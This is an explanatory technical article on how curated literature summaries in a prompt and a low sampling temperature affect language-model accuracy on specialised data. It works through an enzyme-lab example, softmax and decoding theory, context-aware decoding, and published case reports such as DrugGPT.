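# Domain knowledge in the prompt: how well curated summaries and low temperature keep language models accurate on specialised data

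## What a prompt knowledge base is and what it is meant to prevent

A prompt knowledge base is a curated body of domain text, often a set of literature summaries, that someone places whole in a language model's prompt for every query. People who work with specialised data use one, usually together with a low sampling temperature, because they want answers that agree both with what their field has found and with the data at hand. Take a laboratory that studies how well variants of an enzyme survive heat. The staff have a table of measurements and want a model to interpret it. They write ten short summaries of published papers, put the summaries and the table in the prompt, add an instruction to use nothing else, and set the temperature to 0.1. A shortened, invented version of the prompt looks like this:

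```
INSTRUCTION      Use only the summaries and the table below. Do not add
                 outside knowledge. If they do not contain the answer,
                 write "not stated".

KNOWLEDGE BASE   Summary 3. Variants with an added disulfide bond kept more
                 of their activity at 60 °C than variants without one.
                 Summary 7. Calcium at 20 mM slowed the loss of activity
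                 at 60 °C.
                 (and eight more)

DATA             Variant   Added bond   Activity, 30 °C   Activity, 60 °C
                 V1        no           112               31
                 V2        yes           98               74
                 V3        no           105               47
                 V4        yes           91               64

QUESTION         Which variant keeps the largest share of its activity at
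                 60 °C, and do the earlier studies offer an explanation?

SETTING          Temperature 0.1 (sent along with the prompt, not part of
                 its text)
```

The right answer is V2, which keeps 74 of its 98 units of activity, or 76%. Summary 3 offers an explanation, because V2 has the added disulfide bond, a chemical link that stabilises a folded protein.

Working systems use prompts much like this one. In a system that Huh, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multimodal PPG-Based Arrhythmia Detection*, a model writes heart-rhythm reports from a prompt that holds a patient's measurements, statistics on similar cases and excerpts from clinical guidelines. The prompt tells the model to add nothing else, and the temperature is 0.3 or lower. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a literature system for the life sciences whose summarising prompt includes the line "Do not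 add outside knowledge." Both systems first search for the text they put in the prompt, which the laboratory does not do. *Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* (2024) introduced one name for the general idea of writing a field's knowledge into the prompt, "domain-knowledge embedded prompt engineering".

### From the prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev give a rule of thumb in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) that one token is about three quarters of an English word. Ten summaries of 300 words each therefore come to about 4,000 tokens. The summaries, the table, the instruction and the answer must all fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. They fit easily with current models, but Sharpton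 and colleagues warn that models attend unevenly across long inputs, so a model can still fail to use some of the text.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", where "raise" has a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. Before sampling, the software divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature, and a low temperature favours the most likely token more strongly. At a temperature of 0.1, the sentence will almost always continue with "raise", whatever the bank is actually planning.

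The probabilities depend partly on the prompt and partly on parametric knowledge, which the model stored in its weights during training. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) that training a model to predict the next token encourages plausible text and does not directly optimise for factual accuracy. For a well-documented subject, the plausible continuation is often true. This is less likely for an enzyme that few people have written about. Sharpton and colleagues think that hallucination is more frequent on obscure topics, though they describe the evidence as still developing. The laboratory's ten summaries are meant to make the accurate continuation the likely one for such topics too.

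The choice of 0.1 as the temperature rests more on convention than on evidence. Sharpton and colleagues recommend 0.0 to 0.3 for factual and analytical work. *Clinical Text Summarization* tested GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, found that 0.1 worked best, and then used it for all the other models. *Heterogeneous Graph Importance Scoring and Clustering with Automated LLM-based Interpretation* (2026) repeats the conventional advice to use 0 for factual tasks, and adds that there are no systematic studies for interpreting structured technical data, which is close to what the laboratory is doing. Some models also don't let users set the temperature. When Sharpton and colleagues ran their own prompts on six models in June 2026, they used 0 where a model accepted it, but the reasoning models ran only at their providers' defaults.

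### Agreement with the literature and agreement with the data

The laboratory wants an answer that agrees with the domain knowledge in the summaries and also with the measurements in the table. An answer can manage one without the other, and it can match both and still be false. Hallucination, the usual word for fluent output that is false or unsupported, covers several errors that have different causes:

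- A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied text or data contradicts or does not support.
- A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, whether or not the supplied text supports it.
- A fabrication is a specific answer to a question whose answer is absent from the supplied material.

In the laboratory's case, suppose the study behind summary 7 used calcium at 2 mM, but the person who wrote the summary typed an extra zero.

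| Sentence in the output | Supplied material | World | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A disulfide bond joins two cysteines." | In neither the summaries nor the table | True | Faithfulness error |
| "An earlier study slowed the loss of activity with 20 mM calcium." | Matches summary 7 | False | Factual error |
| "V4 keeps the largest share, with 74 units at 60 °C, which fits summary 3." | Fits the summaries, contradicts the table | False | Both |
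| "The assay ran at pH 8.0." (asked for the pH) | Absent | Unknown | Fabrication |

Only the person who curates the summaries can prevent the calcium sentence. Telling the model to stick to its sources cannot prevent it, because the model has already followed them exactly.

Researchers do not agree on what to call these errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. It treats factuality as a separate problem, so a faithful copy of a mistaken summary would not count. It calls unsupported additions to a source text "intrinsic" hallucination, while *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls them "extrinsic" and uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. The two papers would therefore give the cysteine sentence opposite labels. Hallucination rates from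 different papers are comparable only if the papers count the same things.

The cysteine sentence is harmless, but the same kind of error matters more when the supplied material contradicts the model's stored knowledge. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a context that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. A general reader may welcome that correction, but a laboratory whose measurements differ from the textbook does not want the model to answer with the textbook value.

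There is good evidence that language models draw on outside knowledge when analysing scientific data, even when told to use only the data supplied. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude tables of 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers and asked for the 20 best drug targets, ranked only by the features in the table. Claude ranked each table twice, once with the gene names and once with codes such as Gene_088. In colorectal cancer, it ranked the gene KRAS first under its name and fifth under its code. It justified the first place with "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the table contained nothing about inhibitors. Across the four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top-20 places. Two runs of a model can differ for other reasons, so this justification is stronger evidence than the change in ranks. The outside knowledge did no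 measurable damage, since the named and coded rankings recovered the same number of approved drug targets, but nobody can tell from a single answer how much of it rests on the measurements.

The effect was largest where the data were weakest. The named and coded lists overlapped by 90% in acute myeloid leukaemia, where the features separated the candidates clearly, and by 75% in glioblastoma, where they did not. Cuccarese also left literature-mined links between genes and diseases out of the tables, to keep the research community's existing beliefs out of the analysis. The laboratory deliberately supplies those beliefs in its summaries. The summaries may keep the model from inventing biology, but they also suggest which variants should do well, and this can easily influence how the model interprets an ambiguous table.

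### Misreading the table

Of the four sentences, the one about V4 is probably the hardest for a reader to catch. V4 does have the added bond, so the claim fits the literature, and 74 is a real value from the table, but it belongs to V2. Sharpton and colleagues list misreading or misattributing material in the provided text as the risk that remains after a prompt has restricted the model to its sources.

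In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted answers in which a model cited a wrong cell, confused rows or columns, or left out a needed row. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made at least one such error in 14.0% of its answers to questions about Wikipedia tables. With an added instruction to use only the table and match every cited value exactly, the rate was 12.5%. Another model did the counting and agreed with manual inspection about 93% of the time, so the 1.5-point difference is hard to distinguish from no change. The rate varied far more between models, from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama4-Scout. Almost half of Qwen3-8B's flawed answers still reached the right conclusion, so checking only the final answers would have missed them.

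Those were small open models. Larger ones do better, though how much better is less clear. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on 700 table questions with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token. With the table as text, GPT-5.2 got 57% to 58% exactly right and Gemini 65% to 66%. These figures understate ordinary performance, because half the questions were ones that the same two models had mostly failed in a preliminary round. Still, they show that many table errors remain even at the lowest possible temperature. Among more recent models, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.3 out of 100 in *SciTrue* (2026) for judging scientific claims against tables and figures.

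Close reading of supplied text is also a separate skill from recall. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% when answering from a supplied document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. All of these models have since had successors, but a laboratory that picks its model by general knowledge could still pick the wrong one. The document score is also an imperfect guide, because Jacovi and colleagues designed the document tasks to avoid expert-level domain knowledge and mathematical reasoning, both of which the laboratory needs.

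### Retrieval and domain training

The same ten papers could reach the model in other ways. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write a model as a function M with weights θ, which takes an input x and returns an output y. With K for the domain text, and x for the laboratory's question and table, the three methods are:

- Prompt knowledge base: y = M(x, K; θ)
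- Retrieval-augmented generation: y = M(x, R(x, K); θ)
- Domain training: y = M(x; θ′)

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step, R. For each query, the software searches a document collection and places only the passages it finds in the prompt. The model's weights don't change. The collection can be far larger than any context window, but the model depends on the search to find the right passages. If the search returned summary 7 and missed summary 3, the model would have no supplied explanation for V2. Some RAG tools keep the laboratory's two kinds of material apart. *LmRaC* has separate indexes for general domain knowledge and for a user's own experiments, and *Materials Dual-Source Knowledge Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Local Large Language Models in Photocatalysts* runs one search over experimental records and another over articles. The usual similarity search is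 not always worth using. The farming assistant in *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* looks up records with exact queries instead, because its knowledge base is small, curated and frequently edited. A set of ten summaries is smaller still, so all of them can go in the prompt without a search.

Domain training changes the model's weights from θ to θ′. In continued pretraining, the model keeps predicting the next token, but on text from the field; in fine-tuning, it learns from example inputs and outputs. Afterwards it needs no domain text in the prompt, which keeps queries short, although the laboratory would still have to supply the table. Song and colleagues list the drawbacks as the cost of training, the need to retrain whenever the knowledge changes, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. Domain training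 also works on a different scale; PMC-LLaMA, one of their examples, was trained on 4.9 million biomedical articles. It turns the field's findings into parametric knowledge, so an answer no longer comes with a passage to check it against.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show how added text or a lower temperature changes the probabilities in any model of a given kind, but it does not give an error rate for a real task. Case reports, such as the one on heart-rhythm reports, show that a team could build and run a system. They cannot show how much the supplied text contributed unless the team also ran the system without it.

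Controlled experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed, as Cuccarese did with gene names and *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* does with temperature. They can establish a cause for the models and tasks tested. Other studies compare whole methods, and these comparisons are only as fair as their set-up. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which covers questions on clinical guidelines, uses the same system prompt and a temperature of 0.2 for every model. Even with these settings fixed, a weak search step or carelessly prepared summaries can decide the result.

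Measurement studies test how answers are scored, for instance by checking whether a language model used as a judge agrees with human experts. They cannot show that a method works, but they can show that a reported success is weak evidence that it does. For example, a judge that compared the laboratory's answers only with the ten summaries would pass the sentence about V4.

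## Theory: what added text and low temperature do to the model's probabilities

A summary in the prompt and a low temperature act at different stages of the calculation behind each token. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, write it as

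pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Text in the prompt changes the scores themselves, so it can change which token has the highest one. A temperature below 1 only widens the gaps between the scores and one above 1 only narrows them, so the order of the tokens stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory asks which metal ion slowed the enzyme's loss of activity in earlier work. The right answer is calcium. Without summaries, at temperature 1, the model gives calcium a probability of 0.3, magnesium 0.5 and zinc 0.2. Changing the temperature to T raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.2 the power is 5, which gives 0.00243, 0.03125 and 0.00032. After rescaling, calcium has 7%, magnesium 92% and zinc 1%.

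If adding the summaries shifts the probabilities at temperature 1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same calculation gives calcium 97%. The table also includes a case in which the model makes little use of the summaries, so calcium's probability rises only from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Prompt | Temperature | Calcium (right) | Magnesium | Zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| No summaries | 0.2 | 7% | 92% | 1% |
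| Summaries, used | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Summaries, used | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | near 0 |
| Summaries, mostly neglected | 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Summaries, mostly neglected | 0.2 | 36% | 64% | near 0 |

Low temperature raises the probability of whichever answer the prompt and the weights already favour. When the summaries put calcium ahead, a temperature of 0.2 removes most of the remaining errors. When magnesium stays ahead despite the summaries, the same setting makes the wrong answer more common than at temperature 1. In that case, greedy decoding would produce "magnesium" every time, with or without the summaries.

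Freeman and colleagues, who work on heating and cooling systems, write that a lower temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent hallucinations that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model's weights. They therefore don't count lowering the temperature as a way to reduce hallucination.

### Repeatable answers and certain errors

People often check an answer by running the prompt again. Without the summaries, the chance that five runs all answer "magnesium" rises from 3% at temperature 1 to 66% at 0.2 and 97% at 0.1. Over the same range, the chance that a single run gives the correct answer, "calcium", falls from 30% to 0.6%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the answer more stable but less accurate in this case. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that repeated sampling can expose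 disagreement. However, agreement among samples from one model is not independent evidence that the answer is correct.

Real models repeat their errors even at moderate temperatures. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models from 2024 general-knowledge questions with no supporting text. They collected six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. Fewer than 6% of the questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the harder of the two question sets, 60% to 64% of the questions got six wrong answers. The test only checked for the correct answer, so the six wrong answers may have differed from each other, but a vote among them could not have produced a right one.

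Many of those errors probably come from missing knowledge, which a knowledge base can supply. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again with different wording around the question. With realistic requests or instructions to be truthful, 4% to 12% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate."

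Some of these errors were also made with high certainty. The team measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set a threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Depending on the model, the question set and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors were above the threshold. Low temperature can only make such errors more likely. If a wrong token has a probability of 90% at temperature 1, it has more than 99.99% at 0.2. Raising the temperature back to 1 doesn't help much, since all the other tokens together get only 10%. Added text can in principle correct a high-certainty error because it changes the tokens' scores, but it has to change them a lot.

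This may matter more for the models people use, which are trained to follow instructions, than for base models. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

### Likely tokens and likely answers

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable whole answer. Suppose the model can begin its answer with "Calcium" (0.45) or "The" (0.55). "Calcium" leads to a single answer, but "The" can continue as "The added bond" (0.4), "The buffer" (0.35) or "The lower pH" (0.25). Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives these three answers 0.22, 0.19 and 0.14, so the calcium answer is at least twice as likely as any of them. Greedy decoding still begins with "The" and produces the answer about the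 added bond.

A temperature of 0.2 has much the same problem, because it makes the model begin with "The" 73% of the time. If the sharpening applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, the model would give the calcium answer 96% of the time. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) prove that ordinary temperature sampling only approximates this whole-answer sharpening. The approximation is close when the candidate tokens differ little in what can follow them, which is not the case here.

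Even whole-answer sharpening helps only if more probable answers are more often correct. Papagiannis and colleagues show that ordinary temperature sampling is close to optimal when this is true. They also find that, under one rule for how varied the samples should be, the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. This gives some support to low settings for a laboratory that takes one answer per question. When more probable answers aren't more often correct, the best decoder needs an estimate of how likely each partial answer is to end up right. The paper's experiments are on computer code, where running tests can supply that estimate, but the laboratory has no such test for an interpretation of its table.

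### Why models guess

The examples so far assume that the model prefers a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why it does, with one argument about pretraining and another about how developers grade models afterwards.

The pretraining argument starts from a simpler task, which is to label a statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this task if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that makes many mistakes at labelling must therefore also generate many errors. In the paper's notation, err is the rate of errors in generated text, err_iiv is the rate of mistakes in labelling, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies:

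err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small after pretraining, at least for facts with many possible wrong values. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates, and no pattern in the data distinguishes them from the right one. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier form of this result, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. Measurements on a little-studied enzyme are like birthdays, because nobody can derive them from a general rule and few documents repeat them.

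Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. At a low temperature, it would probably have given the same wrong date each time.

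Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

A knowledge base weakens the pretraining argument for every fact it contains. A finding that appeared once or never in the training data is now in the prompt, so the model can read an arbitrary fact instead of recalling it. It can still misread, as it did when it assigned V2's 74 units to V4. The incentive to guess remains for everything the knowledge base leaves out. Kalai and colleagues make this point about retrieval, where binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no confident answer. If someone asks for the assay's pH and the summaries don't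 mention it, the model is again like the student with a blank exam answer. Instructing it to write "not stated" doesn't undo training that rewarded guessing. Adding a confidence target to the prompt helps only if the model's behaviour changes with the target, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether this is true of existing models.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this tendency in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the score of the best token for starting an answer and subtracted the score of the best token for starting an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model favours answering, and the sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. On average, the difference was zero or more for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.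 Two of the three test sets resemble the laboratory's situation. One has questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and the other leaves out a document that the answer depends on.

Under the softmax formula, lowering the temperature magnifies the effect of any difference between two tokens' scores. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the answering token scored 3.25 higher than the abstaining one, which makes it about 26 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 11 million times as likely at 0.2. Low temperature makes abstention just as dependable when the abstaining token scores higher, so it helps a lot when a knowledge base and instructions reverse the difference. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the final scores did. A small classifier trained on that activity made the right decision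 12.2 percentage points more often, but using it requires access to the model's internals.

### What the inevitability theorem assumes

If guessing comes from training, better training could reduce it. A theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) appears to show that no choice of model, training data or prompt can eliminate hallucination completely, but its assumptions are much broader than the laboratory needs.

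Xu and colleagues treat a trained model as a computable function that turns every possible input string into an output string. The truth is another computable function, f, which has exactly one correct output for each string and can otherwise be anything. A model hallucinates with respect to f if it gets at least one string wrong at every stage of its training. Xu and colleagues use a diagonal argument to construct such an f. They list the model's training stages as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible strings as s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and define f so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i. Every stage is then wrong about at least one string. A second construction makes every stage wrong about infinitely many. They deliberately leave out temperature and other details of training and use, so the result does not depend on them.

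The theorem rules out a general problem solver that answers every computable question correctly. Its proof constructs f to disagree with the model, which requires the set of all strings. The laboratory, however, has ten summaries, one table and a finite list of questions. A model that answers all of these questions correctly and fails only on strings that nobody will ever type is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also gives no error rate, since even infinitely many failures can be a vanishing share of all strings.

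Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the default output "I don't know" never hallucinates by their definition. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, that default output is an error wherever f requires something else. The two papers are compatible because they count abstention differently. For a document task, the more useful definition is the one that allows "not stated" as a correct answer.

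### Context-aware decoding

The neglected summaries in the worked example are a problem that temperature cannot fix, because magnesium still had the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method aimed at exactly this case. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the supplied context c and once without it, and compares the scores. With x for the question, y for the candidate token and α for the strength of the adjustment, the new probabilities are

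softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

where both scores also depend on the answer so far. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p(y | c, x) by the ratio p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) raised to the power α, and then rescales. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 the method takes the amount by which the context raised or lowered each token's score and adds it a second time.

The summaries had moved calcium from 0.3 to 0.4, magnesium from 0.5 to 0.45 and zinc from 0.2 to 0.15. With α = 1, the new probabilities are proportional to 0.4²/0.3, 0.45²/0.5 and 0.15²/0.2, which gives calcium 51%, magnesium 39% and zinc 11%. Calcium now leads, and sampling at a temperature of 0.2 raises it to 80%, compared with 36% from temperature alone. The results differ because context-aware decoding amplifies the change that the summaries made to each score, while temperature rescales the whole score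 regardless of its source.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on models that are now several generations old, and the large gains came from those that often failed to follow the document in the prompt to begin with. One of them, LLaMA, answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even when the document listed three. On a test that replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name and asks the model to follow the document, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and it fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered documents.

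Recent models still ignore context, but they also misuse it. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, attributes most failures to ignored or misused context. Stronger models ignored less of it, but misuse stayed above 60% for every model. Contrasting the scores would not obviously reduce misuse, because the table raises the score of "74" whether the model attaches it to V2 or to V4, and context-aware decoding would amplify that number in both cases.

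The laboratory would also have to decide what to include in the context, c. If c holds only the summaries and the table stays with the question, the method gives the literature more weight relative to the measurements as well as to the model's memory. Putting the table in c as well avoids this. More fundamentally, the method needs the model's scores, as Huang points out, so it won't work through a service that returns only text.

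### When the context is wrong

Context-aware decoding amplifies whatever the context contributes, including its mistakes. Huang gives the example of a passage with a wrong date. The token that depends most on the passage may be that date, in which case the adjustment makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate. It would also boost the mistyped 20 mM in summary 7.

Later methods try to adjust the strength automatically. AdaCAD, as *CoCoA* (2025) describes it, sets α separately for each token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the probabilities with and without the context are. The more they differ, the harder AdaCAD pushes towards the context. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the divergence is symmetric, so it can reveal a conflict but not which side is right. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with correct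 and with falsified facts. With falsified facts, AdaCAD's average weight was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

In 267 cases the supplied facts were wrong, but the model had answered correctly without them. Ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of these cases, context-aware decoding in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. All three were right only 11% to 13% of the time, so the stronger methods had mainly turned abstentions into errors. With correct facts, AdaCAD was the best method in the comparison. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 66.8, against 55.7 for ordinary decoding. Pham and Tran conclude that a decoder needs an estimate of how often the context is right. By that reasoning, the stronger methods suit a carefully checked set of summaries better than unfiltered search results.

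Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put the whole family of methods into one formula. The new probability of a token is proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 − τ) · p(y | c, x)^τ

so that τ = 0 ignores the context, τ = 1 is ordinary decoding with the context, and context-aware decoding is τ = 1 + α. Values between 0 and 1 stay between the two sources. Values above 1 go beyond what the context alone supports, and they can also distort the length of an answer by exaggerating the context's effect on the token that ends it. In the neglected-summaries example, calcium overtakes magnesium only when τ is above about 1.3, so staying between the sources would not have helped. No fixed value works for every case. Jiang and colleagues instead let the decoder choose at each token: it goes above 1 if the model's top choice is more probable with the context than without it,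 and stays below 1 otherwise. Where the context was wrong and the model's memory right, this raised the share of correct answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, without losses in the other cases. That is still a poor result for anyone whose summaries contain errors.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) addresses uninformative context, which can also make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Its decoder first determines whether to use the context. In the experiments, most of the benefit came from choosing between ordinary decoding with and without the context, and the contrast was rarely needed. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) applies the contrast to a model's own written reasoning, so that the final answer depends more on the reasoning and less on the question alone.

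Comparing scores with and without the context shows that a token depends on the context, but not that the context supports the resulting sentence. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) checks support directly, using a second, one-billion-parameter model that reads the source and the unfinished sentence after each candidate token. In one example, a model summarising an article about a goalkeeper favours the name "Jeremy", which is not in the source. The checker gives that continuation a low score, and the decoder writes "Nicky" instead. With this help, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries as faithful as those of the 8-billion-parameter version, at the same speed and with half the memory. The checker is less reliable on errors that language models make themselves. Its F1 score for spotting unsupported text, which combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale of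 0 to 100, was 47.6 on those errors, compared with 78.1 on summaries with planted changes.

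## Case reports: how researchers and clinicians use the method

In theory, curated text helps when it makes the right answer more probable than the alternatives, and a low temperature helps only once that has happened. The published applications in this section show what people put in their prompts and how they decided that the output was good enough. Developers supplied worked examples, database extracts, guideline excerpts, sensor readings or an expert's decision rules. None of their systems works exactly like the laboratory's, which puts complete hand-written literature summaries in every prompt.

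### Worked examples in chemistry

*Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* tested its method on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, using 1,280 questions about 40 drug molecules, 40 enzymes and 40 crystals. The correct answers came from three public databases. The methods section does not state the temperature setting.

For each property, the prompt contained an expert role and worked examples. The molecular weight example counts the atoms in acetaminophen (paracetamol), multiplies each count by the element's atomic weight and adds up the results. Other examples state a rule, such as the limits a molecule should meet to work as an oral drug, or quote a value. The paper describes this material as the thought processes of chemistry and biology experts. However, several examples cite "existing knowledge up to the last update in January 2022",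 which is how a chatbot refers to its training data, so a language model probably helped to write them. Several simulated experts then answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

The baselines were four standard prompts: the plain question, the question with solved examples, an expert role alone, and the instruction "Let's think step by step". The new method did better than these on nearly all properties of molecules and crystals, and on more than half of the enzyme properties. Hallucination fell for three of the four question types. It rose for numerical answers that follow by logic, namely molecular weight and the numbers of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors. The model readily answered these questions but often got them wrong, and step-by-step reasoning helped little with arithmetic. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so this result may not hold for them.

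The score itself also needs care. With C for the share of questions that the model answered at all and A for its average accuracy over all questions, the paper defines hallucination as

H = 1 − A/C

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and earns 40 points, so H is 0.2. With a new prompt, it answers all 100 and earns 60 points. Accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but H doubles to 0.4. Which measure matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

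Numerical questions had five options in order of size. The right option earned a full point and a neighbouring one earned 0.4, so a blind guess earned about 0.33 points on average, while a refusal earned nothing. For several crystal properties, the prompts also gave a typical range and added "It's very encouraged to give a hypothesis between that range." The laboratory's instruction to write "not stated" is meant to discourage guessing.

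The supplied knowledge also contained mistakes. The example for molecular density asks about acetaminophen but gives the density of isopropanol. The example for crystal density multiplies the three edge lengths of the repeating unit to get its volume, which is correct only if all angles are 90°. This method overstates the volume by 15% for the iron nitride in the other crystal examples, which has one angle of 120°. Molecular density was one of four properties for which supplying knowledge had no obvious advantage, but the study doesn't show that the mistaken example was the cause.

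Two further results bear on the laboratory's plan. Accuracy on enzymes rose with the number of publications about them, which suggests that the model was still relying on what it had learned in training. A worked example about one enzyme shows what an answer should look like but doesn't give the facts about another. Under every type of prompt, hallucination was lowest for questions that came with several known properties of the substance. Supplying those properties is closer to what a prompt knowledge base does. But this group had only three kinds of question, and one of them asked whether a molecule was suitable as a drug. The researchers had chosen all 40 molecules for their drug properties or potential, so answering "yes" every time would probably have scored well.

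### Knowledge-consistency prompting for drugs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, describe DrugGPT, which answers questions about drug choice, doses, side effects and interactions. It uses three language models in sequence. The first identifies the drugs, diseases and symptoms in a question. The second selects relevant knowledge about them from the UK National Health Service website, Drugs.com and the literature database PubMed. The third writes the answer. The selection step makes the system a form of retrieval, but the third model's prompt is much like the laboratory's, with domain text, a question and a restriction.

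The restriction, which the researchers call knowledge-consistency prompting, has two parts. The "to do" part is "Only use the knowledge provided to answer the inquiry". The "not to do" part begins "Do not make assumptions not supported by the provided content" and also forbids personal opinions and interpretations, but it ends with an instruction to "summarize and interpret" the content objectively. This wording would be a problem for a laboratory that wants the model to interpret a table. The researchers use a separate instruction, evidence-traceable prompting, to have the model show which knowledge it used and where that came from, so that a clinician can check it.

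DrugGPT scored higher than every other model tested on all eight existing test sets. Its lead over GPT-4 was small on questions from US medical licensing exams (88.2% against 83.5%) but large on drug interactions (97.1% against 62.8%). The larger gains were on questions whose answers can be looked up, and the tests drew partly on the same source as the knowledge base. For a test about Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the researchers took the interacting drugs from Drugs.com. DrugGPT got 93.5% right and GPT-4 got 56.5%, while random guessing would score 50%. These results are good evidence that the system can find and use a supplied fact, but little evidence of whether it can interpret new measurements.

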